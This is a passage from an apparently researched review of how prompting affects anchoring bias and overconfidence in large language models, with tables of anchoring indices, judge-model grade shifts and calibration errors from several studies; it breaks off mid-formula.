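Anchors have little effect on a model that already knows the answer. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) measured the same model's anchoring index as exactly 0 on general-knowledge questions and 0.90 to 1.01 on questions about invented quantities. Bose notes that the anchor was the only information the model had about the invented quantities, so adopting it was arguably rational. Anchoring tests therefore need questions about which the model knows something but not the answer. Jhang screened for known answers before the main experiment and downgraded the anchoring results for three of the six model configurations to descriptive. Questions about future events avoid the problem because nobody knows the answers yet.

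Models may also have memorised answers from published experiments. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) reuses Tversky and Kahneman's United Nations question with its original anchors, alongside versions with other groups of countries and other numbers. A model's training text probably includes the original question and its results. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) instead uses 200 newly generated management scenarios. Each anchoring test has two versions that differ by one sentence, such as "Do you intend to allocate more than 87% for this purpose?" New scenarios reduce the risk of memorised answers, but the question in these tests is how much a manager should allocate, which has no true answer.

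A warning about anchoring creates a similar problem because it reveals what the experimenter is studying. Bose ran the same tasks with and without naming the experiment. Naming it did not reduce anchoring, but in a test of conformity it raised one model's rate of following a wrong majority from 0% to 83%. If a warning changes a model's answers, the model may be giving the answers it has learned to expect from such an experiment.

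Repeated runs can make the evidence look stronger than it is. Huang and colleagues asked each question 100 times after a high anchor and 100 times after a low one, then tested whether the answers differed. This shows reliably how one model responds to one question, but thousands of answers to sixty questions are not thousands of independent pieces of evidence about how the model would respond to a new question. Jhang accounts for this by resampling whole questions, which keeps all the answers to a question together, so the margin of error reflects the number of questions. Huang and colleagues also removed the highest and lowest 15% of answers before testing. That limits the influence of extreme answers, but it makes the answers look less variable than they were, so an ordinary significance test finds differences too easily.

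Missing answers can make a prompt seem to reduce a bias when it hasn't. Suppose a model states 90% for a hundred answers and gets 70 right. A prompt then makes it decline the twenty hardest questions, of which it had got five right, but doesn't change its other answers or their stated probabilities. It now gets 65 of 80 right, or 81%, so its measured overconfidence falls from 20 points to about 9. In one of Bose's experiments, the software didn't recognise curly apostrophes, so it counted refusals as unreadable output, which hid the main result.

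Researchers should report refusals and unreadable answers separately for each prompt, and check whether their conclusion holds under the least favourable assumption about the missing answers. Jhang does this for probabilities by filling gaps with 0% or 100%, whichever weakens the finding more. In a test of hindsight bias, one incomplete item out of 90 was enough to overturn a significant result.

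A debiasing instruction gives a model advice, but it also makes the prompt longer and may change the format of the answer. For example, in *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026), adding French translations of English words to English test questions seemed to raise a small French language model's scores by 5 to 9 percentage points. But the questions with translations also had a French answer template, while the others had an English one. When all the questions had the same template, relevant translations raised scores by 2.33 points and unrelated ones by 2.60, so the content of the translations made no useful difference.

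The comparison prompt needs the same care. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) compares a debiasing reminder with one of similar length that asks only for things like a clear, properly formatted choice. In *CogBias* (2026), contrasting prompts share the same general instructions and differ only in whether they encourage or discourage the bias. Differences in wording can affect results even when the prompts don't mention confidence. Kim and Kang found that in 4 of 20 comparisons, replacing a plain question with a request for a short answer changed which of two confidence measures had the lower expected calibration error (ECE).

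A prompt that asks for objections usually produces a longer reply, and the added length could itself change the model's confidence. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found no consistent link between longer reasoning and changes in confidence. That makes length a less likely explanation, but researchers can easily check it by recording reply lengths.

### What would a convincing test look like?

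A convincing test compares the model's answers to the same questions with nothing added, with a neutral instruction and with the debiasing prompt. The neutral instruction should match the debiasing prompt in length and position. "Ensure that your prediction is clearly written and on its own line" would be a fair match for Schoenegger's warning about initial values. A follow-up such as "Could you be wrong?" should be compared with a neutral follow-up, perhaps "Please give your final probability," because any second message gives the model another chance to answer.

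A test of anchoring should try each of the three prompt versions with no anchor, with high and low random numbers, and with high and low figures from a reliable source, for a total of fifteen requests per question. Compared with the neutral instruction, a good prompt would lower both the anchoring index and the Brier score when the anchor is random, without reducing the use of reliable figures or worsening answers to questions that contain no anchor. The last condition matters because users often won't know whether a request contains a misleading number.

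Researchers should choose the wording on one set of questions and test it on another. Otherwise, the chosen prompt may suit only the questions used to select it, a risk that grows with the number of prompts they try. Fixing the analysis beforehand also helps. Before collecting the main data, Jhang published the hypotheses, the rules for missing answers and the smallest change worth caring about, which was 0.10 for the anchoring index. The test should cover several models from different developers, since a prompt that corrects one model's error can cause an error in another, as the Brier example shows.

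The most important requirement is a large enough set of real outcomes. Michael and colleagues found a partial substitute in questions about lifespan. A model predicts the age at which someone will die and states the probability that its guess is within, say, ten years of the truth. Official life tables supply the actual probability, so the result doesn't depend on when one person happens to die, but few questions that people ask about the future have such tables.

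For ordinary events, luck makes small improvements hard to detect. If the right probability is 70%, moving an estimate from 90% to 70% improves the Brier score by 0.04 on average, but the score on any one question gets 0.08 worse if the event happens and 0.32 better if it doesn't. With a hundred unrelated questions, the average improvement would be slightly more than twice its standard error, which is about the least that researchers usually accept as evidence. Detecting a move from 75% to 70% with the same confidence would take more than 1,300 questions. A hundred questions can therefore reveal a large correction, but a prompt that shows no improvement on them may still have a small benefit.

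## Do prompts make models less influenced by a suggested number?

The main tests of prompts against anchoring fall well short of that standard. Most ask models for prices or quantities instead of probabilities, and most measure how far an answer moved without checking whether it became more accurate. In these tests, prompts that tell a model to be careful, think again or reason step by step have not reliably reduced an anchor's influence. Making the model set out its own criteria has helped on some questions, and a warning has helped on one labelling task.

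### How much do suggested numbers influence models?

Huang and colleagues compared eleven models on SynAnchors, a set of 100 questions. In sixty of them, the model classifies a quantity as higher or lower than an anchor and then estimates it. One of these is about how much water the world's commercial avocado growers use in a year. The true figure is 6.9 billion cubic metres, and the anchors are 3.65 billion and 10.85 billion. The other forty questions follow an unrelated remark. For example, "The number of socks in your drawer: 939" comes before a question about the number of trees in the Amazon rainforest.

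A comparison question counted as anchored if the answers after the high and low anchors differed significantly and the anchoring index was above 0.4. Each unrelated remark contained only one anchor, so Huang and colleagues compared answers with and without the remark. These questions counted as anchored if the answers differed significantly and the average relative change was above 20%, where

relative change = |answer with the remark − answer without it| / answer without it

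| Model | Comparison questions anchored | Unrelated remarks anchored | All questions anchored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 50.0% | 61.1% | 60.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 47.7% | 67.5% | 57.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.3% | 20.0% | 37.0% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 12.8% | 27.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 31.7% | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-235B (reasoning) | 33.3% | 5.0% | 22.0% |

Across all eleven models, the share of anchored questions ranged from 22% to 61%. The 61% is unreliable because it comes from the smallest model, which often gave unreadable answers. The percentages imply that only two of that model's sixty comparison questions had enough readable answers to count. The 57% for Llama-3.2-1B is based on about 84 questions.

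The two reasoning models had the lowest anchoring rates, but this is weak evidence that reasoning reduces anchoring. DeepSeek-R1 was anchored on only two fewer questions than GPT-4o, and unrelated remarks affected it slightly more often. Qwen3 answered each comparison question 30 times per anchor instead of 100, so a significant difference was harder to detect on those questions. The reasoning models also differ from the others in size and training, and DeepSeek-R1 generated the candidate questions used to build the test.

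Both measures have flaws. A model with an index of 0.39 on every comparison question would count as never anchored. The relative change can be large without any anchoring. Suppose a model answers 80 half the time and 120 half the time, whether or not it has read the remark. Pairing its answers at random gives an average relative change of 21%, which is over the threshold. The significance test should rule out most such cases, but the relative change still reflects how erratic a model is as well as how far the remark moved its answers. Small models may look more anchored partly because they are more erratic.

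Kraishan tested reasoning more directly by asking Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1 the same questions with extended reasoning on and off. Kraishan couldn't switch reasoning off in DeepSeek-R1 or a Qwen3 reasoning model, so compared them with non-reasoning models from the same developers. The questions were thirty of Malberg and colleagues' management scenarios, five for each of six biases. Kraishan measured the shift in a model's average answer as a fraction of the answer scale's length.

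On Malberg and colleagues' anchoring questions, which offer eleven answers on a percentage scale, all seven models moved toward the anchor. The shifts ranged from 0.11 to 0.20 of the scale and averaged 0.16, or about 16 percentage points. Over the six biases combined, the reasoning models were no less biased than their counterparts. Their estimated bias was 0.03 of the scale higher, with a 95% interval for the difference from −0.01 to 0.07.

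An average over six biases could hide a benefit specific to anchoring. The Qwen3 reasoning model did have the smallest anchoring shift of the seven models, but anchoring did not fall reliably as models reasoned for longer. The range of lengths was narrow, because the limits Kraishan set often had no effect or were far above what the models used. Claude averaged 437 tokens of reasoning under the lowest limit and 620 under the highest, which was 8,192. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens under every limit. These results therefore don't show how reasoning at much greater length affects anchoring.

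A number that the prompt labels as random barely affects some newer models' answers. In Jhang's experiment, the anchoring index for random numbers was about 0.95 for Qwen3-8B with reasoning off, but only 0.04 for gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol also had small indices, although GPT-6.1 Sol had answered too many of the questions correctly in a preliminary check. The effect was not statistically significant for Sonnet or gpt-oss.

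Kraishan's scenarios don't label the anchor as random, so a model could take it as a clue. The missing label could explain part of the gap between Kraishan's results and Jhang's, although the two also tested different models on different questions. According to Jhang, Borjigin and colleagues' AnchorBench (2026) is designed to separate plausible anchors from irrelevant ones across several prompt pathways.

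### Prices, quantities and percentages

Much of the remaining evidence concerns prices. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (Takenami, Huang and colleagues, 2025), models played sellers who were instructed to use anchoring in a negotiation. The tactic influenced models much as it influences people, and Jhang reports that reasoning models were less susceptible. However, a buyer can infer something from an opening price about what the seller hopes to get, so a buyer who ignored it completely would be negotiating badly.

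In the pricing scenario of *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI*, the anchoring index was 13.12% for GPT-4o and 5.67% for GPT-4.5. The other models gave the same price every time, whatever the anchor. This would be expected if a model had a fixed answer to the scenario, and it might not hold on a harder question.

Estimating a percentage is similar to estimating a probability because both run from 0 to 100%. *Anchors in the Machine* tested six small models on percentage questions and found a median shift of 7.17 percentage points between low and high anchors, compared with 20 points in Tversky and Kahneman's wheel-of-fortune experiment. This doesn't show that models are less susceptible than people, because the human figure comes from one question and the models' figure from several. The models' figure is also an expected value computed from the probabilities they assigned to different answers,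 not an average of answers they wrote.

| Study | What the model estimates | Influence of the anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Quantities and prices | 22% to 61% of questions anchored |
| Jhang | Quantities | Index for random numbers of 0.04 for gpt-oss-120b and 0.95 for Qwen3-8B |
| Takenami and colleagues | Negotiated prices | Similar to the effect on people |
| *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI* | Prices | Index of 13.12% for GPT-4o, 5.67% for GPT-4.5, none for the others |
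| *Anchors in the Machine* | Percentages | Median shift of 7.17 points |
| Kraishan | Percentages, from eleven options | Average shift of about 16 points |

None of these models had to estimate the probability of an event. When the answers were percentages, they were mostly shares, such as how much of a budget to allocate. The difference matters most near 0% and 100%. A shift of 16 points takes an estimate from 50% to 66%, but it takes a 2% estimate to 18%, which is nine times as high. A model might resist such a shift because 18% is plainly too high for a rare event, but the results for budgets and avocados don't show whether it would.

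The size of the effect also depends on researchers' choices. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) demonstrates this by testing anchoring in 2,430 ways, combining nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and the answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. Researchers who each run only one combination could reach different conclusions, so a prompt that works in one experiment needs testing in others.

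### Asking the model to think harder

Lou and Sun found that none of the debiasing prompts they tried reliably removed an anchor's influence on GPT-4-era models. They asked the models 62 questions, with 30 runs in each condition, but tried the prompts only on the twelve questions whose anchors were opinions attributed to experts. The prompts told the model to reason step by step, set out principles before answering, ignore the expert's figure, or reflect on its answer.

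The failure of the instruction to ignore the figure is the most informative result. A model that reasons step by step may give an expert's opinion some weight, which need not be a mistake. That justification no longer applies once the user has said to ignore the opinion. However, twelve questions are a small sample.

Huang and colleagues tested prompts on all 100 SynAnchors questions, but with only two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Four of their methods work through the text of the conversation.

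- A carefulness prompt tells the model to interpret the question carefully and think cautiously.
- Background knowledge gives the model a relevant fact that doesn't reveal the answer. For a question about plastic waste from British homes, it was the number of households in the country.
- Self-revision shows the model its answer and asks it to "rethink the above answer and give a more accurate answer."
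- A two-phase prompt asks the model to work out its own criteria for the answer, as if it had seen no reference value. The model can write up to 128 tokens of reasoning before it answers again.

The table gives the share of questions that counted as anchored.

| Prompt | Llama: comparison questions | Llama: unrelated remarks | Llama: all | Qwen: comparison questions | Qwen: unrelated remarks | Qwen: all |
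|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.3% | 29.0% | 34.7% | 43.3% | 35.0% | 40.0% |
| Carefulness | 38.3% | 34.3% | 36.8% | 46.7% | 37.5% | 43.0% |
| Background knowledge | 43.3% | 62.2% | 50.5% | 38.3% | 42.5% | 40.0% |
| Self-revision | 36.7% | 41.0% | 38.4% | 55.0% | 37.5% | 48.0% |
| Two-phase reasoning | 19.0% | 33.3% | 24.7% | 34.5% | 50.0% | 40.8% |

Asking the models to be careful didn't help. Both were slightly more influenced by the suggested number, by one to three questions in a hundred, but chance could easily produce changes that small. Human experiments give little reason to expect better, since warnings and prizes don't help people resist an anchor that someone else supplies.

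Self-revision barely changed Llama's overall rate and raised Qwen's by eight points. The request is to change something, but it doesn't identify what is wrong, and the anchor is still in the conversation when the model tries again. Background knowledge had the worst result on Llama, more than doubling the rate for unrelated remarks. This may be because the added facts can contain numbers, such as 27.8 million households, that act as further anchors.

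The two-phase prompt gave the only large improvement. The number of comparison questions on which Llama gave an anchored answer fell from 23 of 60 to 11 of 58, and Qwen's rate fell too. A second chance to answer can't explain the improvement, because self-revision also gives the model one and did much worse on the same questions. The improvement seems to come from the instruction to look for reasons that don't depend on the anchor, which resembles the advice to consider the opposite.

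On the unrelated remarks, the two-phase prompt raised the rate for both models, from 29.0% to 33.3% for Llama and from 35.0% to 50.0% for Qwen. Qwen's increase is why it shows no overall gain. The prompt instructs the model to set aside a "given initial reference value," but a remark about socks contains no such value, so the instruction may have had nothing to remove. Llama's average relative change fell slightly, from 27% to 25%, even though a few more questions crossed the threshold, so for Llama, at least, the apparent harm may be mostly noise.

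Huang and colleagues had a true value for each question, but they compared the prompts only on how much the anchors influenced the answers. They therefore did not show whether the two-phase prompt, which reduced that influence from 34.7% to 24.7% for Llama, also made its estimates more accurate.

### Asking "Are you sure?" and restating the number

Asking a model to reconsider can even increase the influence of a suggested number. In *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations* (2026), models recommended a price in a conversation that also contained a suggested price. When the user then asked "Are you sure?", Claude often replaced its recommendation with the suggested price, even when that price was implausible. ChatGPT revised its recommendation more cautiously.

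The follow-up "Are you sure?" is close to Hills's "Could you be wrong?", but it may seem to hint that the answer is wrong, and if the conversation contains another number, that number is the obvious replacement. Whether doubt helps probably depends on what the model is asked to doubt. A question about the suggested price ("What argues against this figure?") doesn't hint that the model's answer is wrong, and is closer to what the car experts did when they argued against the anchor.

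Kraishan's instruction to restate every number in the request reduced the average anchoring shift on all five anchoring questions and in five of the seven models. The reduction was only 0.015 of the scale, out of a total shift of 0.16, so about nine-tenths of the anchor's influence remained. With five questions, the result just missed conventional significance (p = 0.057). Kraishan notes that this one-line prompt reduced anchoring on every question, while extra reasoning did not, and considers it an easy measure worth testing. But a reduction of 1.5 percentage points would matter little to most users, even if it is real.

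Mentioning an anchor may not protect against it. Huang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the anchor less often in its reasoning on questions where anchoring was weak. This is only a correlation, and the model may have mentioned the anchor less because it had other information to use. Still, the finding suggests that a better instruction would direct the model to that other information instead of back to the number.

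### Warnings to models that grade

Developers often use one model to grade another's work, and the grader may see a score from an earlier round. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such scores influence the new grade. Eight models graded the same twenty texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the threshold for acceptance. The texts were summaries, code reviews, creative writing and answers to factual questions. In one condition the model saw only the text. In another it was also told that the text was a revision, and in a third it was told this and given an attempt number and an earlier score.

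The earlier scores were random numbers below 4, unrelated to the quality of the text, but the models were not told this. The experiment produced 185,271 valid grades.

| Model | Change in average grade after seeing an earlier score | Change in acceptance rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
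| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

For every model except Llama-3.1-8B, the 95% interval for the change in grade lay below zero. The grades from two of the strongest models changed most, although SynAnchors might lead one to expect stronger models to be affected less. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning did not prevent the effect. The test used only twenty texts, so the results could differ for other texts.

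It isn't clear that all of this is anchoring. Every earlier score was a failing one, so the model may have given a lower grade because it was pulled toward the number or because it learned that someone had rejected the text. GPT-4.1's average grade for one piece of creative writing was 5.00 with no history, 4.80 when the model read that the text was a revision, and 4.36 when it also saw a score. The model's probabilities for each grade were almost the same whether that score was 1.0 or 3.9. This looks more like a reaction to a rejection than a pull toward a particular number. A real rejection would be some evidence about a text's quality, though weaker evidence once the text had been revised.

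Kapetanovic and colleagues then tested two prompts on GPT-4.1 with a single summary. In one, they asked for a step-by-step analysis of each grading criterion, and in the other they warned the model to disregard earlier scores, attempt numbers and revision history. The last column shows how much the grade rose for each extra point in the earlier score, which is comparable to an anchoring index.

| Prompt | Average grade with no history | Average grade with an earlier score | Change | Rise per point of earlier score |
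|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 | 0.27 |
| Step by step | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 | 0.51 |
| Warning | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 | −0.01 |

With the warning, the model's grade no longer depended on whether the earlier score was high or low (last column). But seeing any earlier score still lowered the grade by as much as before. An index that only compares two anchors would have missed this drop, because both anchors are below the model's ordinary grade.

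In the table, the warning raised the average grade both with and without an earlier score in view, so the gap between the two conditions stayed about the same. With an earlier score in view, the average rose from 3.82 to 4.04. Comparing that only with the original 4.25 would wrongly suggest that the warning removed about half of the effect. Step-by-step analysis also raised the grade given without an earlier score, and it widened the gap.

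The warning worked better on a task with known answers. GPT-4.1 assigned one of three compliance labels to 441 marketing messages that people had already labelled. The model saw each message with a wrong label. For 222 messages, this was a mistake made by an older classifier, and for the other 219, the researchers assigned it. The number of messages that the model labelled correctly is the total across both groups.

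| Prompt | Correct with no earlier label | Correct with a wrong earlier label | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 215 (49%) | 175 (40%) | −40 |
| Step by step | 231 (52%) | 187 (42%) | −44 |
| Warning | 229 (52%) | 213 (48%) | −16 |

Wrong labels made the model lose 40 correct answers under the standard prompt and 16 under the warning. The evidence is clearest for the 219 messages that the older classifier had got right. On these, the wrong label lowered accuracy by 7.8 percentage points under the standard prompt and not at all under the warning (95% interval for the difference: 1.8 to 13.7 points). With step-by-step reasoning, the model classified more messages correctly overall but was no more resistant to wrong labels.

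A warning may work better for labels than for grades because a model told to ignore an earlier label still has the definite task of classifying the message again. Grading is less definite, and knowing that a text has already failed can affect the whole assessment. This is only a guess, since the evidence comes from one model, one summary and one set of messages.

The labelling test also could show only the warning's benefit, because every earlier label in it was wrong, whereas in practice some would be right. The older classifier was right on 219 of the 441 messages, slightly more than GPT-4.1 without any label. If the classifier's errors were spread evenly over the two wrong labels, Bayes' rule implies that its label should roughly double the odds of the answer it names. If the warning made GPT-4.1 disregard the label, the model would then lose evidence about as good as its own judgement.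 Researchers would have to test the warning with the classifier's actual labels, right and wrong, to find out whether it improves accuracy overall.

Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend leaving irrelevant history out of the request where the workflow allows it.

### Does a second anchor cancel the first?

The only approach that helped in Lou and Sun's experiment was showing the model a high and a low anchor together. They conclude that users should collect hints from several angles so that no single hint dominates. They tested the method only on GPT-4 and the twelve questions with expert opinions.

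On one question, GPT-4's average answer was 10.00 when the prompt contained a factual hint but no expert's opinion. When the prompt included one expert's opinion and an instruction to reason step by step, the average was 13.52 with one expert's figure and 8.73 with the other's. With both opinions, the average was 10.07, almost the same as with neither.

On at least four of the twelve questions, the second anchor only replaced the pull of one number with the pull of a point between two. The answer with both opinions was near the midpoint of the two single-opinion answers and far from the answer with no opinion. The question above doesn't fit this pattern. The midpoint of 13.52 and 8.73 is 11.13, and the answer with both opinions was 1.06 away from that midpoint but only 0.07 away from the answer with neither.

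How much this matters depends on what the anchors are. If they are the opinions of two competent forecasters, moving toward the midpoint may be sensible, because the average of two people's estimates is usually more accurate than one person's. A model that returned to its original answer would be ignoring both opinions. If the anchors are random, the midpoint is as irrelevant as either number, and moving toward it adds a new error.

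Experiments can also make the method look better than it would be in use, because researchers usually place their anchors on either side of the truth. The midpoint of the two avocado anchors is 7.25 billion cubic metres, close to the true 6.9 billion, so a model that saw both could do very well by choosing the midpoint, without using any information about avocados. A user who wants to offset a misleading number doesn't know the right answer, so they can't tell where to put the second anchor.

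With probabilities, the natural way to offset a suggested number is to add its mirror image, such as 30% for 70%. The two numbers always average 50%, so for rare events they still pull the answer too high. Suppose a model would ordinarily give X a 5% chance of bankruptcy, and moves a fifth of the way toward the average of any numbers it sees. It would answer 18% after seeing 70% alone, and 14% after seeing both 70% and 30%. The second number undoes less than a third of the shift, and the answer is still almost three times the original 5%.

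A better test would put both anchors on the same side of the answer the model gives without anchors. If that answer is 10, the researcher could show 14 and 20 together. A model that averages the two influences would move up toward 17, whereas one that distrusts both anchors because they conflict would stay near 10.

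## Do prompts make models less overconfident about their answers?

Some prompts bring a model's confidence closer to its accuracy on hard questions. The clearest reductions in overconfidence come from changing a request's layout, either by asking for confidence before the answer or by presenting the model's answer as if a user had written it. There is weaker evidence for telling a model to consider losing or to avoid certain words. Much of the improvement seems to come from lowering confidence in general, which can make a model underconfident on easy questions.

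### How large is the error?

Michael and colleagues found a 9-point gap between average confidence (88%) and accuracy (79%), but this gap combines errors in opposite directions. The table averages over their eleven models, and its last two rows come from their lifespan questions.

| Questions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles from a law-school entrance test | 84.0% | 58.6% | +25.4 |
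| Science trivia | 91.0% | 96.2% | −5.2 |
| SAT reading comprehension | 82.0% | 94.4% | −12.4 |
| Age at death, to within 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% | +24.6 |
| Age at death, to within 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% | −11.5 |

The models were overconfident on the hard questions and underconfident on the easy ones. People show the same pattern, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. It arises because confidence falls less than accuracy as questions get harder. When the models had to predict an age to within one year instead of twenty, their confidence fell by 46 points, but their chance of being right fell by 82 points.

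Which questions are hard depends on the model. On the logic puzzles, four of the eleven models got about 96% right and were slightly underconfident on average. The other seven got 37% right and stated an average confidence of 78%. All eleven date from 2024 or 2025, and newer models will find fewer of these questions hard, so the averages in the table are probably out of date. The pattern may well persist on questions that newer models find difficult.

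An instruction that lowered every confidence figure by nine points would remove the average error, but it would make the models even more underconfident about science and reading.

Michael and colleagues suggest that prompts encouraging reflection and self-criticism might help, because asking people why they might be wrong reduces their overconfidence. They didn't test such prompts. They did ask the models for "an honest reflection of how likely you believe it is" that the answer is correct, and several prompts also told the model to give special consideration to how confident it should be. The models were still overconfident by 9 points, but without a comparison that left out these instructions, we can't tell whether the instructions helped.

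### What did the earlier prompts achieve?

Tian and colleagues (2023) found that when models trained on human feedback were asked to state a probability with each guess, the stated probabilities were better calibrated than the models' token probabilities. But in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2024), Xiong and colleagues found that stated confidence usually fell between 80% and 100%, and that the prompts they compared brought only modest improvements.

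These conclusions are compatible, because stated confidence can be the better of two measures and still be much too high. Tian and colleagues compared stated confidence with another measure of the same model's confidence, which training on human feedback had already damaged. Xiong and colleagues tested whether stated confidence matched accuracy.

Fact-and-Reflection prompting (Zhao et al., 2024) has the model list facts relevant to the question and reflect on them before it answers. Zhao and colleagues reported that this improved calibration. But the method changes the reasoning that leads to the answer, so it can change both the answer and the model's confidence.

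Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, later tested two of the older methods on nine sets of science questions. Asking for several guesses, as Tian and colleagues did, cut Claude 3 Sonnet's average expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.33 to 0.16 and Llama-3-70B's from 0.27 to 0.17, but GPT-4o's only from 0.23 to 0.22. It also lowered the accuracy of Claude and GPT-4o by three to four percentage points. A method from Xiong and colleagues, which samples three answers and combines their stated confidence, gave all three models a higher ECE than a plain request did.

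Later comparisons of stated confidence with token probabilities have had conflicting results. Michael and colleagues obtained token probabilities from three models and found that stated confidence was usually slightly better calibrated than those probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six models with published weights and found the opposite, with an average ECE of 0.61 for stated percentages and 0.22 for the probabilities of the answer letters.

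Differences in method could explain the conflict. Michael and colleagues' models wrote out their reasoning before answering. Once the reasoning names option C, the letter C is almost certain to follow, whether or not it is right, which inflates the token probability. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked for a separate percentage for each of the four options, and these percentages, unlike the probabilities of the four letters, could add up to far more than 100%.

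### Asking for confidence before the answer

Xu and colleagues' own method, Answer-Free Confidence Estimation, changes the question format. In one request, the model reads ten questions and estimates how many it can answer correctly, without answering them. In a separate request, it answers the same questions. An estimate of seven counts as 70% confidence, which the researchers compare with the share of questions it answers correctly. The questions came from school, university and expert-level tests in physics, chemistry and biology.

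The table gives the average ECE over the nine combinations of subject and level.

| Model | Plain request for an answer and confidence | Answers, then estimates number right, in one request | Estimates number right without answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 0.270 | 0.247 | 0.145 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.332 | 0.387 | 0.138 |
| GPT-4o | 0.232 | 0.179 | 0.132 |

The middle column serves as a control, where the model also gives a number out of ten but answers the questions in the same request. That didn't help Claude at all, so estimating a count can't explain its improvement, which came from separating the estimate from the answers. The paper's text gives GPT-4o's reduction relative to the plain request as 58%, but the results for individual subjects show that this was Claude's reduction and that GPT-4o's was 43%.

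The method changed each model's average accuracy by no more than 0.3 percentage points compared with the plain request. Its effect on calibration depended heavily on how difficult the questions were. The next table compares the expert-level questions with easier ones from school and university biology, where the models got between 87% and 96% right.

| Model | Expert questions: plain | Expert questions: estimate without answering | Easy biology: plain | Easy biology: estimate without answering |
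|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

On the easy questions, Llama and Claude went from excellent calibration to noticeable error, and much of that error must be underconfidence. Llama got 90% of the university biology questions right. Since confidence cannot exceed 100%, overconfidence could account for at most 10 points of its 17-point ECE, which leaves at least 7 points of underconfidence. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the method may cause underconfidence on easier tasks.

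Asking a model to estimate its score without answering the questions can also overcorrect when the questions are hard. GPT-4o got 36% of a hundred questions right on SimpleQA, a difficult test of factual knowledge. Its average confidence was 78% when it answered and then estimated its score, but 25% when it estimated without answering. The method turned 42 points of overconfidence into 11 points of underconfidence. That is still a large improvement, though the paper's figure of 6 points for the remaining expected calibration error must be a mistake, because this error can't be smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy.

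For many users, the greater limitation is that the estimate covers a whole group of questions. If the estimate is seven right answers out of ten, the user still doesn't know which three to check. Xu and colleagues found that groups of five worked about as well as groups of ten, but they didn't report whether confidence could distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The method is more useful for deciding whether to trust a model with a type of task than for deciding whether to trust a particular answer.

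In another experiment, they asked the models to answer as an expert, a layman or a randomly chosen person. The models were more confident as the expert and less confident as the layman, but their accuracy hardly changed. Telling an overconfident model to answer as a layman might therefore improve its ECE without making its confidence any better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

Xu and colleagues suspect that producing an answer dominates the model's reasoning, so the model defaults to a standard level of confidence, but they haven't tested this. A simpler possibility is that a model becomes more confident in an answer once the conversation shows that answer as the model's own.

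### Presenting the model's answer as the user's

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested that possibility. They gave a model a multiple-choice question and one of its four options as the answer, then asked how confident it was in that answer. The answer appeared either in the model's own turn of the conversation or in the user's message. Moving the answer to the user's message is also a change of format, and a user can do it by copying a model's answer into a new conversation and asking how likely it is to be correct.

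All six models were more confident when the answer seemed to be their own. The table shows averages across the six models on questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. The first method measures confidence as the probability the model gives the token "true" when asked whether the answer is true. In the other two, the model states its confidence as a percentage or as a phrase from "very low" to "very high".

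| How the researchers measured confidence | Extra confidence in own answer (points) | Extra ECE | Extra Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability of "true" | 15.8 | 0.098 | 0.088 |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 | 0.179 | 0.195 |
| Verbal phrase | 26.8 | 0.261 | 0.252 |

The size of the effect varied greatly between models. For stated percentages, it was 35 points in Qwen3-30B and less than 2 in Llama-3.1-70B. GPT-5.2, the only commercial model in the study, stated percentages 11 points higher for its own answers than for answers presented as the user's. Presenting the answer as the user's lowered its expected calibration error by 0.087, but the improvement in its Brier score was not statistically significant.

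In one of Michael and colleagues' tests, the prompt told each model that a prepared answer was its own earlier answer, although the model hadn't written it. About 52% of these answers were right. Claude Sonnet 4 gave them an average confidence of 96%, while OpenAI's o3 gave them 54%. This suggests that some models can judge an answer labelled as their own quite sceptically, but the test had no version that attributed the answers to someone else, so it doesn't measure the effect of the label.

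The test exaggerates the benefit. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues had models rate their confidence in each of the four options, so three-quarters of the answers rated were wrong, and almost anything that lowered confidence would have improved calibration. In normal use, a model rates only the option it chose, which is right much more than 25% of the time.

A simple calculation shows how much a general reduction could achieve here. If every confidence figure falls by d, the Brier score improves by

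2d(c − a) − d²

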